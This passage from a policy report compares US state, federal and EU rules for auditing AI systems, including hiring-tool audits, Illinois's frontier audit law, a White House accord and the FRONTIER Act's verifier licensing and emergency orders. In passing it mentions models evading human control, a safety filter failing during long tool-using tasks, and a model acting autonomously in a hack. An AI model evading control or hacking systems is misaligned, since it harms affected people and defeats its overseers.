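The act accepts four routes to that discovery: feedback from others, testing, following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review. Only a vendor that relies on an internal review must also substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework, so a vendor that found the age gap through testing wouldn't need to.

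A vendor that relies on the NIST profile would presumably bring a dated record of the review, a table matching its own practices to the profile's suggested actions, and an expert to explain them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might help show that the vendor followed another recognized framework. The court would still have to decide what "substantially complies" means when the profile's suggestions are optional. Because the act refers to the most recent version of the profile, a revision by NIST could change what Texas companies have to show.

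The defense is probably useful in few cases. Under the act, a worse outcome for older applicants isn't enough to prove intent, so a vendor with an accidental gap of nine points may not need a defense. A vendor that set out to discriminate could hardly claim to have discovered the discrimination later. The defense is most useful when one team did something that the rest of the company didn't know about.

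Colorado dropped a defense of this kind before it took effect. The state's 2024 AI act would have protected a company that could prove it had found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent framework. The legislature postponed the act, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which applies from January 1, 2027. The new law concentrates on notices, explanations and human review for people affected by automated decisions. It omits both the earlier act's duty to run a risk management program and its AI RMF defense.

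California gives audits a less formal role that may matter more for the hiring model. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have treated bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence in discrimination cases. A court can consider how good and recent the testing was, what it covered, and how the employer responded to the results. A passed audit would therefore help the supermarket chain but not guarantee that it won. The chain could point to an audit that found a gap of 1.4 points, and a rejected applicant could reply that the vendor had since retrained the model.

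### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires some employers to get AI audits, but few people check whether they do. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

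The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which for a tool that produces scores compares how often each group scores above the median. If 55% of men and 45% of women score above it, the ratio for women is 45 divided by 55, or about 0.82. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination suit. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so it would miss the age bias that worries the supermarket chain.

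In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt, a situation the researchers call "null compliance." An employer whose audit went badly also has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt, because a published ratio could help someone sue the employer.

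The city could have investigated further, but a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that it had done little. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, three-quarters went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

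The law depends heavily on complaints, but rejected applicants rarely know that a tool scored their application or that the tool's audit is missing. Larger fines alone wouldn't have solved this. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of use counts separately, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could already owe nearly $550,000.

### Disclosure in California and New York

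The state laws on frontier AI avoid part of this problem because they cover few companies and define them by computing and revenue thresholds. A large frontier developer is one that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template that California adopted first and that New York and Illinois followed closely.

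| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Safety framework must describe the use of outside assessors | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Reports on new models must cover outside evaluators' involvement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
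| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In California and New York, a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and its safeguards. With each new model, the developer must also summarize how much outside evaluators were involved, though it could comply by reporting that none were.

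Both states considered going further. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030. New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Disclosure can still have legal force, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and bans materially false statements about its compliance. If a company's framework promises that an outside group will test whether each model can help someone build biological weapons, the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company skips the test. This risk of a penalty also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less in its framework.

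### Illinois's audit requirement

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), gives that date, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* says he signed it on a Monday, which fits July 6. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit requirement as a shift from having companies document how they manage risk to having them show that the process works.

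The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. The main terms are:

- **Auditor:** The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
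- **Payment:** The developer can pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the findings.
- **Access:** The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict note-taking.
- **Report:** The auditor describes whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, the strength of its internal controls, the audit's methods, and any conflicts of interest.
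- **Publication:** The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

These terms prevent an auditor's fee from depending on a good result, which is the crudest form of pressure. The developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year, much as plants could under Gujarat's old rules. Unlike Gujarat, Illinois doesn't limit how many consecutive years an auditor can serve the same client, and it doesn't require a state body to license the auditor or repeat any of its work.

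Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to an established set of rules, but frontier AI has no equivalent. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and both claim to meet the requirement.

The audit mainly assesses process, checking whether the developer met the act's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the act doesn't specify which standards or how much risk is acceptable. A developer with lax limits on dangerous capabilities could pass if it kept to those limits.

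An unfavorable audit report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. If an auditor reports that a developer released a model without the tests its framework promised, the attorney general can use the report as a lead and sue the developer for breaking its framework. Only the attorney general can bring such a case, and private citizens can't sue under the act. The attorney general may have to start from an incomplete report, because the act gives the state access to it "with redactions". The developer must describe and justify those redactions as far as it safely can, and keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward.

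The penalties are small for companies of this size. The $1 million maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which the act starts to apply, and about the lowest cost that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a moderately thorough frontier audit. A developer that cared only about money might skip its first audit and risk the fine, although the bad publicity could cost it more.

Illinois has a good answer to null compliance. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement each year before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The emergency management agency will publish a list of those that have filed, which anyone can compare with the audit reports on companies' websites. In New York City, nobody has a list of the employers that should have published an audit. Developers will share the cost of running the Illinois scheme.

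The act sets a deadline for publishing an audit report once the developer receives it, but not for finishing the audit. A developer that hired its auditor in January 2028 might not have its first report to publish until much later that year.

The Illinois act also lets a federal document replace part of the state's requirements. The state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that includes equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. A developer that declares it will follow that document complies with the act to the extent that it does so, and violates Illinois law if it falls short. Illinois could therefore enforce federal guidance against a company that chose to follow it. None of NIST's AI guidance currently qualifies, because it doesn't require any company to undergo an audit.

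### Government contracts and false claims

The federal government can require AI testing without a new law by making it a condition of purchase. Under White House budget office guidance from April 2025, agencies must test AI and prepare an impact assessment before using it in decisions that seriously affect people. In December 2025, the office told agencies that buy large language models to ask vendors for documents such as model cards, which summarize a model's intended uses, limits and test results. Neither policy requires an independent audit, although an agency could require one in a contract.

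If the vendor failed to provide the audit, the agency could end the contract. If the vendor lied about the results to get paid, the Justice Department could use the False Claims Act, as it has against defense contractors that reported inflated security scores.

Sales to private buyers fall under laws against deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that makes misleading claims about its product, whether or not any law required the company to test it. Several recent cases turned on test results:

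- **IntelliVision** advertised face recognition software with no racial or gender bias. In a case the FTC announced in December 2024, its complaint pointed to NIST tests in which the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth.
- **Workado** advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said in 2025 that independent testing had found 53% on general text.
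- **Pieces Technologies** sold hospitals an AI tool that summarizes patients' records, and advertised fewer than one severe error per 100,000. It settled with the Texas attorney general in 2024 and denied wrongdoing. The settlement requires it to explain how it calculates such figures, or have an independent auditor substantiate them.

The IntelliVision case shows how another agency can use NIST's published test results for enforcement. By the 3/*n* rule, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support its claim of a severe error rate below one in 100,000.

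Deception law has a gap because a vendor that never mentions age bias hasn't made a false claim about it. It is most useful when companies make public promises or when rules such as SB 53 require them to describe their tests.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) made such a promise on September 29, 2026, when they signed an accord with President Trump. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

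The tech firms that signed the accord agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The controls should cover what models can do and whether they hack into other systems. Some of the firms already did some of this. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

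Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. He signed a separate order renaming AI the same day, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), but that order doesn't turn the companies' promises into legal duties.

In early October Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force met the companies on December 3 and agreed on the first dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

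- **By December 31, 2026,** each company forms an internal safety team, hires an external auditor, and announces a roadmap for its technical controls.
- **By January 31, 2027,** each company has minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

Under the schedule, companies are to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. Those standards are internal, so each company can set its own. The schedule also has no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan points out, and no date for publishing a report.

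The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September, the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls worked. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to an auditor who will "monitor model safety". The first job is mostly a review of a company's process, while the second would require testing its models repeatedly.

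The accord's biggest omission, which Desai noticed in September, is still that it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that "third-party assessment" covers several related ways for outsiders to assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI. A company could choose an undemanding one. Anthropic and OpenAI might present the evaluators they already host as their auditors, though METR has said it never meant to claim that its earlier work was auditing. Even the Illinois act, which has a loose rule on competence, bans financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit.

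Supporters see the accord as a reasonable first step. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balances room for innovation against regulation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was skeptical of relying so heavily on companies to police themselves. The accord does set dates that outsiders can check. By January 1, reporters can ask all six companies whom they hired, and a company without an answer would be embarrassed.

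The accord could still gain some legal force through other laws. If a company falsely announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC could treat this as deceptive, provided the claim mattered to customers. But Duball noticed that the FTC wasn't among the agencies Trump listed to deal with misuse of AI. Investors could also sue a company selling shares if it misled them about an audit.

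California offers a more direct route. If a company copied its accord promises into the safety framework it must publish under SB 53, the state's attorney general could penalize it for breaking them. The promises would become enforceable only if the company chose to include them.

Private plaintiffs are also trying to use California's SB 53, although it doesn't let them sue over violations. After an OpenAI model was involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a class action accused OpenAI of breaking the state's computer crime law. The plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't escape liability on the grounds that its model acted autonomously, Duball reported. If a court accepts that argument, companies could have a stronger financial reason to get a thorough audit than they have under the accord.

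## How would the bills before Congress enforce audits?

Several bills in Congress would turn the accord's promise of outside auditors into a legal duty, though none is law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets deadlines for handling an audit report, fines for missing them, and a procedure for suspending a dangerous model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors. It went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte's name on it.

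### Which companies need an audit

The July text sorts developers into three tiers. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous three years, including affiliated companies.

| Tier | Threshold | Audit duty |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None, but it must report on each new model and on serious incidents |
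| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | A yearly audit of compliance with its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus an IVO's assessment at least every six months |

The hiring model's vendor would almost certainly fall outside all three tiers. The bill is about catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model would have to do this by providing weapons assistance that isn't publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

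A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says that tying coverage to large investments spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. But a company is covered only if it passes both the revenue and the spending threshold. A company that spent $12 billion on a model and kept it for internal research might earn almost nothing, and it would then need no audit. A new Commerce Department official, the under secretary for AI security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could close this gap.

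### Following a framework and having a good one

The yearly audit checks whether a large developer follows its published safety framework. Its terms are close to those in Illinois, so the developer picks and pays the auditor, who doesn't need a license.

The IVO assesses whether the framework and the company's risk management in practice are good enough. Suppose a framework promises to test a model for help with biological weapons only if the model first passes a very hard biology exam. A company that gives every model the exam and obeys the rule would pass the compliance audit, but an IVO should point out that the exam is too hard to catch every dangerous model. The IVO must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally.

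The IVO measures the company against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $10 billion in benefits a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the model passes. If the chance were 1 in 50, the expected loss would be $20 billion a year and the model would fail.

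Nobody can currently measure such a probability to within a factor of 200, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The definition also lets benefits to a company's customers offset risks to people who never use the model. Regulations could narrow the range, because the bill directs the under secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments, but the July text itself doesn't set a maximum risk.

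### Getting and losing a license

To become an IVO, an organization would submit a plan listing its tests, methods, staff and subcontractors. The under secretary could license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk mitigation.

Taken literally, this standard is very hard to meet because no agreed method exists for measuring loss of control. A strict under secretary might license nobody for years. No assessments would then take place, because the duty to hire an IVO starts a year after the first license goes to an organization with capacity to take on work. In practice, an under secretary would probably accept the best available plan, even if it fell short.

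The rules on revocation give an IVO good reason to report problems. The under secretary must revoke its license if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO that stays quiet to please a client therefore risks its whole business. The rules may even lead IVOs to over-report, listing every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

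An IVO could also lose its license for a misleading plan, a loss of independence or outdated methods. The threat of revocation would be weaker if only two or three IVOs existed, because revoking one license could leave some developers without an assessor. The two voting machine laboratories present a similar problem.

The under secretary could also order extra assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. These resemble Gujarat's back-checks, but the bill doesn't require them to be random or done by a different IVO.

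**Immunity.** A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over any loss from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that met its legal obligations could not, as a matter of law, be found to have committed willful misconduct. The bill's definition of willful misconduct comes from the law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines.

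The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making material misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so, so its main sanction is loss of the license. If an IVO lied about a model that was later involved in a cyberattack that cost companies $2 billion but hurt nobody, those companies couldn't sue the IVO.

Some immunity makes practical sense, because a small nonprofit could hardly insure itself against a disaster costing billions, and the best evaluators might not apply without protection. But the clause fits awkwardly with the argument for IVOs made by Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he said that nobody can write perfect rules for such a fast-moving technology, and that a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" would work better. Under the bill, that accountability would depend almost entirely on one official's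 willingness to revoke licenses. Limiting the immunity to IVOs that hadn't been grossly negligent would preserve more accountability.

### An unfavorable report, day by day

Suppose an IVO finds that a company's filter blocks questions about biological weapons in an ordinary chat but often fails when the model works through a long task with tools. The IVO recommends that the company switch off those tools for unvetted customers until it has repaired the filter. The bill's calendar would then run like this:

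| Latest day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the under secretary and the company at the same time |
| 14 | The company gives the IVO a written description of what it has done or intends to do |
| 21 | The IVO gives the company a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 30 | The company sends the under secretary a summary of the findings, along with the IVO's opinion |
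| 30 | The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report |

Sending the report to the company and the government at the same time improves on current practice, because the company can't soften the findings before the government sees them. On paper, the IVO also has broader access than most evaluators do today, covering unredacted records, staff and systems. It must describe any important limits in its report.

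The company can redact the public copy to protect interests such as trade secrets and security. If the attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the under secretary has 30 days to review it. The under secretary and the attorney general can see the full report at any time. The text is less clear about the yearly compliance audit. One provision gives the under secretary only a redacted copy on request, while another requires the company to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

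The public would learn that the filter had failed, unless the company redacted that part, but might not learn whether the company's response was adequate. The bill requires the company to publish the IVO's first report but not the opinion issued up to three weeks later. It also exempts assessment materials held by the under secretary from freedom of information requests.

This timetable does not require the company to switch off the tools in the meantime. If the IVO concludes that the problem has gotten worse or that the company's account of its repairs was wrong, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. The company and the IVO then go through a similar exchange, with a final deadline of 21 days.

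### Does a company have to fix what the IVO finds?

The fines look severe, at up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation. A company that refused to hire an IVO for a year could owe $365 million, whereas Illinois caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is more than a fifth of its average daily revenue. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who has opted in can sue, but a federal case suspends a state's case over the same violations.

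However, the fines don't cover everything:

| Duty | Daily fine of up to $1 million? |
|---|---|
| Hire an IVO and give it access | Yes |
| Describe the planned fixes and report to the under secretary on time | Yes |
| Publish the redacted report | Yes |
| Tell the truth in the report to the under secretary | Yes |
| Follow its own published framework | Yes |
| Make the fix that the IVO recommended | No |

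In the example, the company could write on day 14 that it will eventually improve the filter but won't switch off the tools. The IVO would call this inadequate on day 21, and the company would forward that opinion by day 30. The company would have met every deadline while leaving the tools on.

Other parts of the bill could still apply. If the company promised the under secretary a repair that it never meant to make, it could be fined for the misrepresentation. If it wrote the repair into its framework and then didn't carry it out, it would be subject to the daily fine for breaking its framework. That gives a reluctant company a reason to keep the repair out of the framework. The under secretary's licensing regulations must also cover circumstances "mandating corrective action". Those regulations might create a duty to make repairs, but the bill doesn't list breaches of them among the violations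 it fines.

The list also seems to contain a drafting error. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in, which imposes no duty on companies, but omits the next subsection, which requires companies to keep records. The sponsors may have meant to cite the record-keeping subsection.

If every recommendation were binding, a private firm would be writing legal orders for its own client, and an overcautious IVO could demand expensive changes for little benefit. Congress could instead give the under secretary, say, 30 days to confirm or reject a disputed recommendation, and fine the company only for ignoring a confirmed one. A public official would then make the decision, and the company would have someone to appeal to.

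### Emergency orders

The bill treats imminent danger separately. If an IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary doesn't have to act on the referral and can also act without one. The steps are:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. It takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
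2. The company has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the application.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the company applies on the last day and the secretary uses the full 30 days, only five are left to issue a final order.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it by making a new finding on current facts.

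The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million per day, ten times the ordinary maximum, and anyone who willfully violates one can go to prison for up to ten years.

The trigger is broader than the word "emergency" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a risk can qualify even if the disaster itself isn't close. A model with a small but material chance of contributing to an attack within the next few years arguably poses such a risk today. A cautious secretary might welcome this flexibility, but it could also allow politically motivated abuse.

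The bill does limit that abuse. The secretary must give written reasons for a final order, publish it and inform Congress. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. The export controls on Fable 5 in June would have been unenforceable if such a risk was a substantial part of the reason for them. The government might get around this by citing a different reason, such as access by foreign rivals. A provisional order that lapsed would also never have to be published.

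Because nobody has to approve a model before its release, a developer could release one between two assessments, and the government could stop it only if it found an imminent risk.

### Why the licenses wouldn't come from NIST

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have had the director of NIST's AI center, then called CAISI, license the IVOs. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Trahan's office, describes a center established by statute that would also develop voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the director would have overseen evaluations of American and foreign AI systems.

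The FRONTIER Act gives licensing to the new under secretary instead. Its July text mentions neither NIST nor the center.

This matters for a standards body because licensing is a regulatory power. A center that both wrote test methods and licensed IVOs would judge applicants partly by how closely they followed its methods, and it might be slow to admit that a method had failed. Developers that now share models with the center voluntarily might also become more guarded if its director could put their auditor out of business. Under the FRONTIER Act, NIST could remain a non-regulatory agency and publicly criticize a method that licensed IVOs were using.

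The disadvantage is that most of the government's experience of testing frontier models would be in a different office from the one making licensing decisions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that the only basis for the under secretary's position is a single line in the bill's definitions. That official would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and judge whether each applicant's benchmarks were adequate. The bill authorizes no budget for this work, and the only fees it provides for cover the cost of registering developers.

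A compromise could follow the system for voting machines, in which NIST evaluates a testing laboratory's competence and the Election Assistance Commission decides whether to accredit it. NIST's AI center could similarly publish an opinion on an applicant's methods before the under secretary decides on the license. This would need only a short amendment.

Another House proposal would keep the AI center closer to NIST. An amendment to H.R. 9363 from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation through the under secretary for standards and innovation, a title similar to the one NIST's director holds now.

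### The fight over state laws

The July bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosure, outside audits or incident reports related to catastrophic risk. It would presumably displace the Illinois audit requirement and most of California's SB 53. States could still regulate how employers use AI, so New York City's hiring audits could continue. Laws that protect children and rules for states' own purchases of AI would also remain in force.

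Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws specifically regulating AI model development. The July version covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date.

Another problem is that the July text would ban state laws at least a year before developers had to hire auditors. Suppose it became law on March 1, 2027. The ban would apply at once, but large developers would have until March 2028 to publish a federal framework and hire a compliance auditor. If the first IVO got its license in December 2027, very large developers would have until December 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first six-monthly report might not arrive until mid-2029.

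Illinois's audits, due to start in January 2028, would never begin, but the federal compliance audits would start only two months later. California's duty to publish and follow a safety framework is already in force, and its federal replacement wouldn't start for a year. The gap would be shorter for other disclosures, because the bill's reports on new models have no delayed start and the under secretary would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. A state could argue that existing duties aren't "new" and therefore survive, though a court might well disagree.

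Supporters value a single set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the bill, prefers uniform standards to fifty different state laws. OpenAI, which also called for yearly independent audits in its June blueprint, endorsed the bill. One federal law would presumably be cheaper for it to follow than several state laws. Fathom, which has an interest in the bill because it promotes IVOs, called it the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification.

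Critics mostly objected to the override, not the audits. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so many state laws. The consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, objecting that the draft would replace state action with federal oversight frameworks "that do not yet exist" (quoted in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*). The July version partly addressed Bullock's objection by narrowing the override, but the calendar above shows that Public Citizen's objection still has merit.

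Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* added that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is mostly right, though the bill lets any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, so an employee could report that a model had escaped its developer's control. An employee who knew only that the company had misled its IVO could not use that channel, and the bill does not protect employees from being fired for speaking up.

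By September the critics had broad support. The signatories of a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for mandatory independent audits, safety standards set by the government rather than companies, and federal rules that states could exceed.

### Three stronger bills in December

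By early December, three frontier AI proposals had dropped the override. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
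|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests models | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How the government can stop a release | By blocking a dangerous model | By withholding approval, which every release of an advanced model needs | By order of the commerce secretary |
| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Whatever approval requires | Binding standards set by the government |
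| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The bills differ mainly in who has to act when the evidence is unclear. The FRONTIER Act lets a model go on sale unless the government steps in, while the MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, keeps it off the market until the government approves it. Requiring approval would close the gap between an adverse report and a repair, because the government could refuse permission to a company that ignored a recommended fix. But any delay at the regulator would also delay the company. In the encryption program, one product waited 250 days for a reviewer, which shows what can happen if the office is short of staff.

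A few months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising ideas and said the law should require all companies to have them.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to having a public body do the audit. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, so the company would neither choose nor pay its examiner. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This liability would give developers a financial reason to fix a model even if no regulator ordered it, an incentive largely missing from the July FRONTIER Act.

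Beyond testing, the draft would let NIST's AI center require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain a set level of human oversight. This would be a drastic change, since the center has never been able to require anything. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, gives the sponsors' reasons. Jacobs, a California Democrat, said no industry gets to police itself and called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, stressed clear rules, an outside check on companies' work and room for states such as Utah to set their own safeguards.

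Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Under the July FRONTIER Act, compliance audits would start after a year and IVO assessments after at least that long. An 18-month wait might be realistic for an agency that has to recruit evaluators, but companies will have released several new models by then. Because the SAFE AI Act would leave state laws in place, Illinois's audits could cover part of the gap.

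Congress has not settled on an approach. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a different draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would combine a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block models and an override of state laws.

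Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

Congress has written AI bills quickly but has been slow to vote on them. *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill only seven weeks after the June draft. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, would have to be reintroduced.

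## How does European law tie standards and audits to market access?

The bills before Congress are mostly about frontier developers, while the European Union's AI Act also covers ordinary products. Once the Act's rules for high-risk AI apply, a vendor will have to complete a conformity assessment before it sells a hiring model in the EU. The vendor may do that assessment itself, as with most high-risk systems.

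### How a standard gets legal force

The EU has regulated many products in roughly this way since 1985. The law sets broad goals, and private standards organizations fill in the technical detail. For AI, the process has five steps:

1. The law states essential requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), which is the AI Act itself, requires vendors of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. It gives no figure for an acceptable age gap.
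2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards. It first did so for AI in 2023 and revised the request in 2025.
3. A joint committee of the two organizations, JTC 21, drafts the standards.
4. The Commission reviews each finished standard. Its checklist asks, for example, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
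5. A vendor that follows the cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat its product as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers.

A standard that completes these steps is called a harmonised standard. Following it is voluntary, but a vendor that does not follow it must show another way that its product complies. The European Commission stresses that a standard has no such legal effect before the citation.

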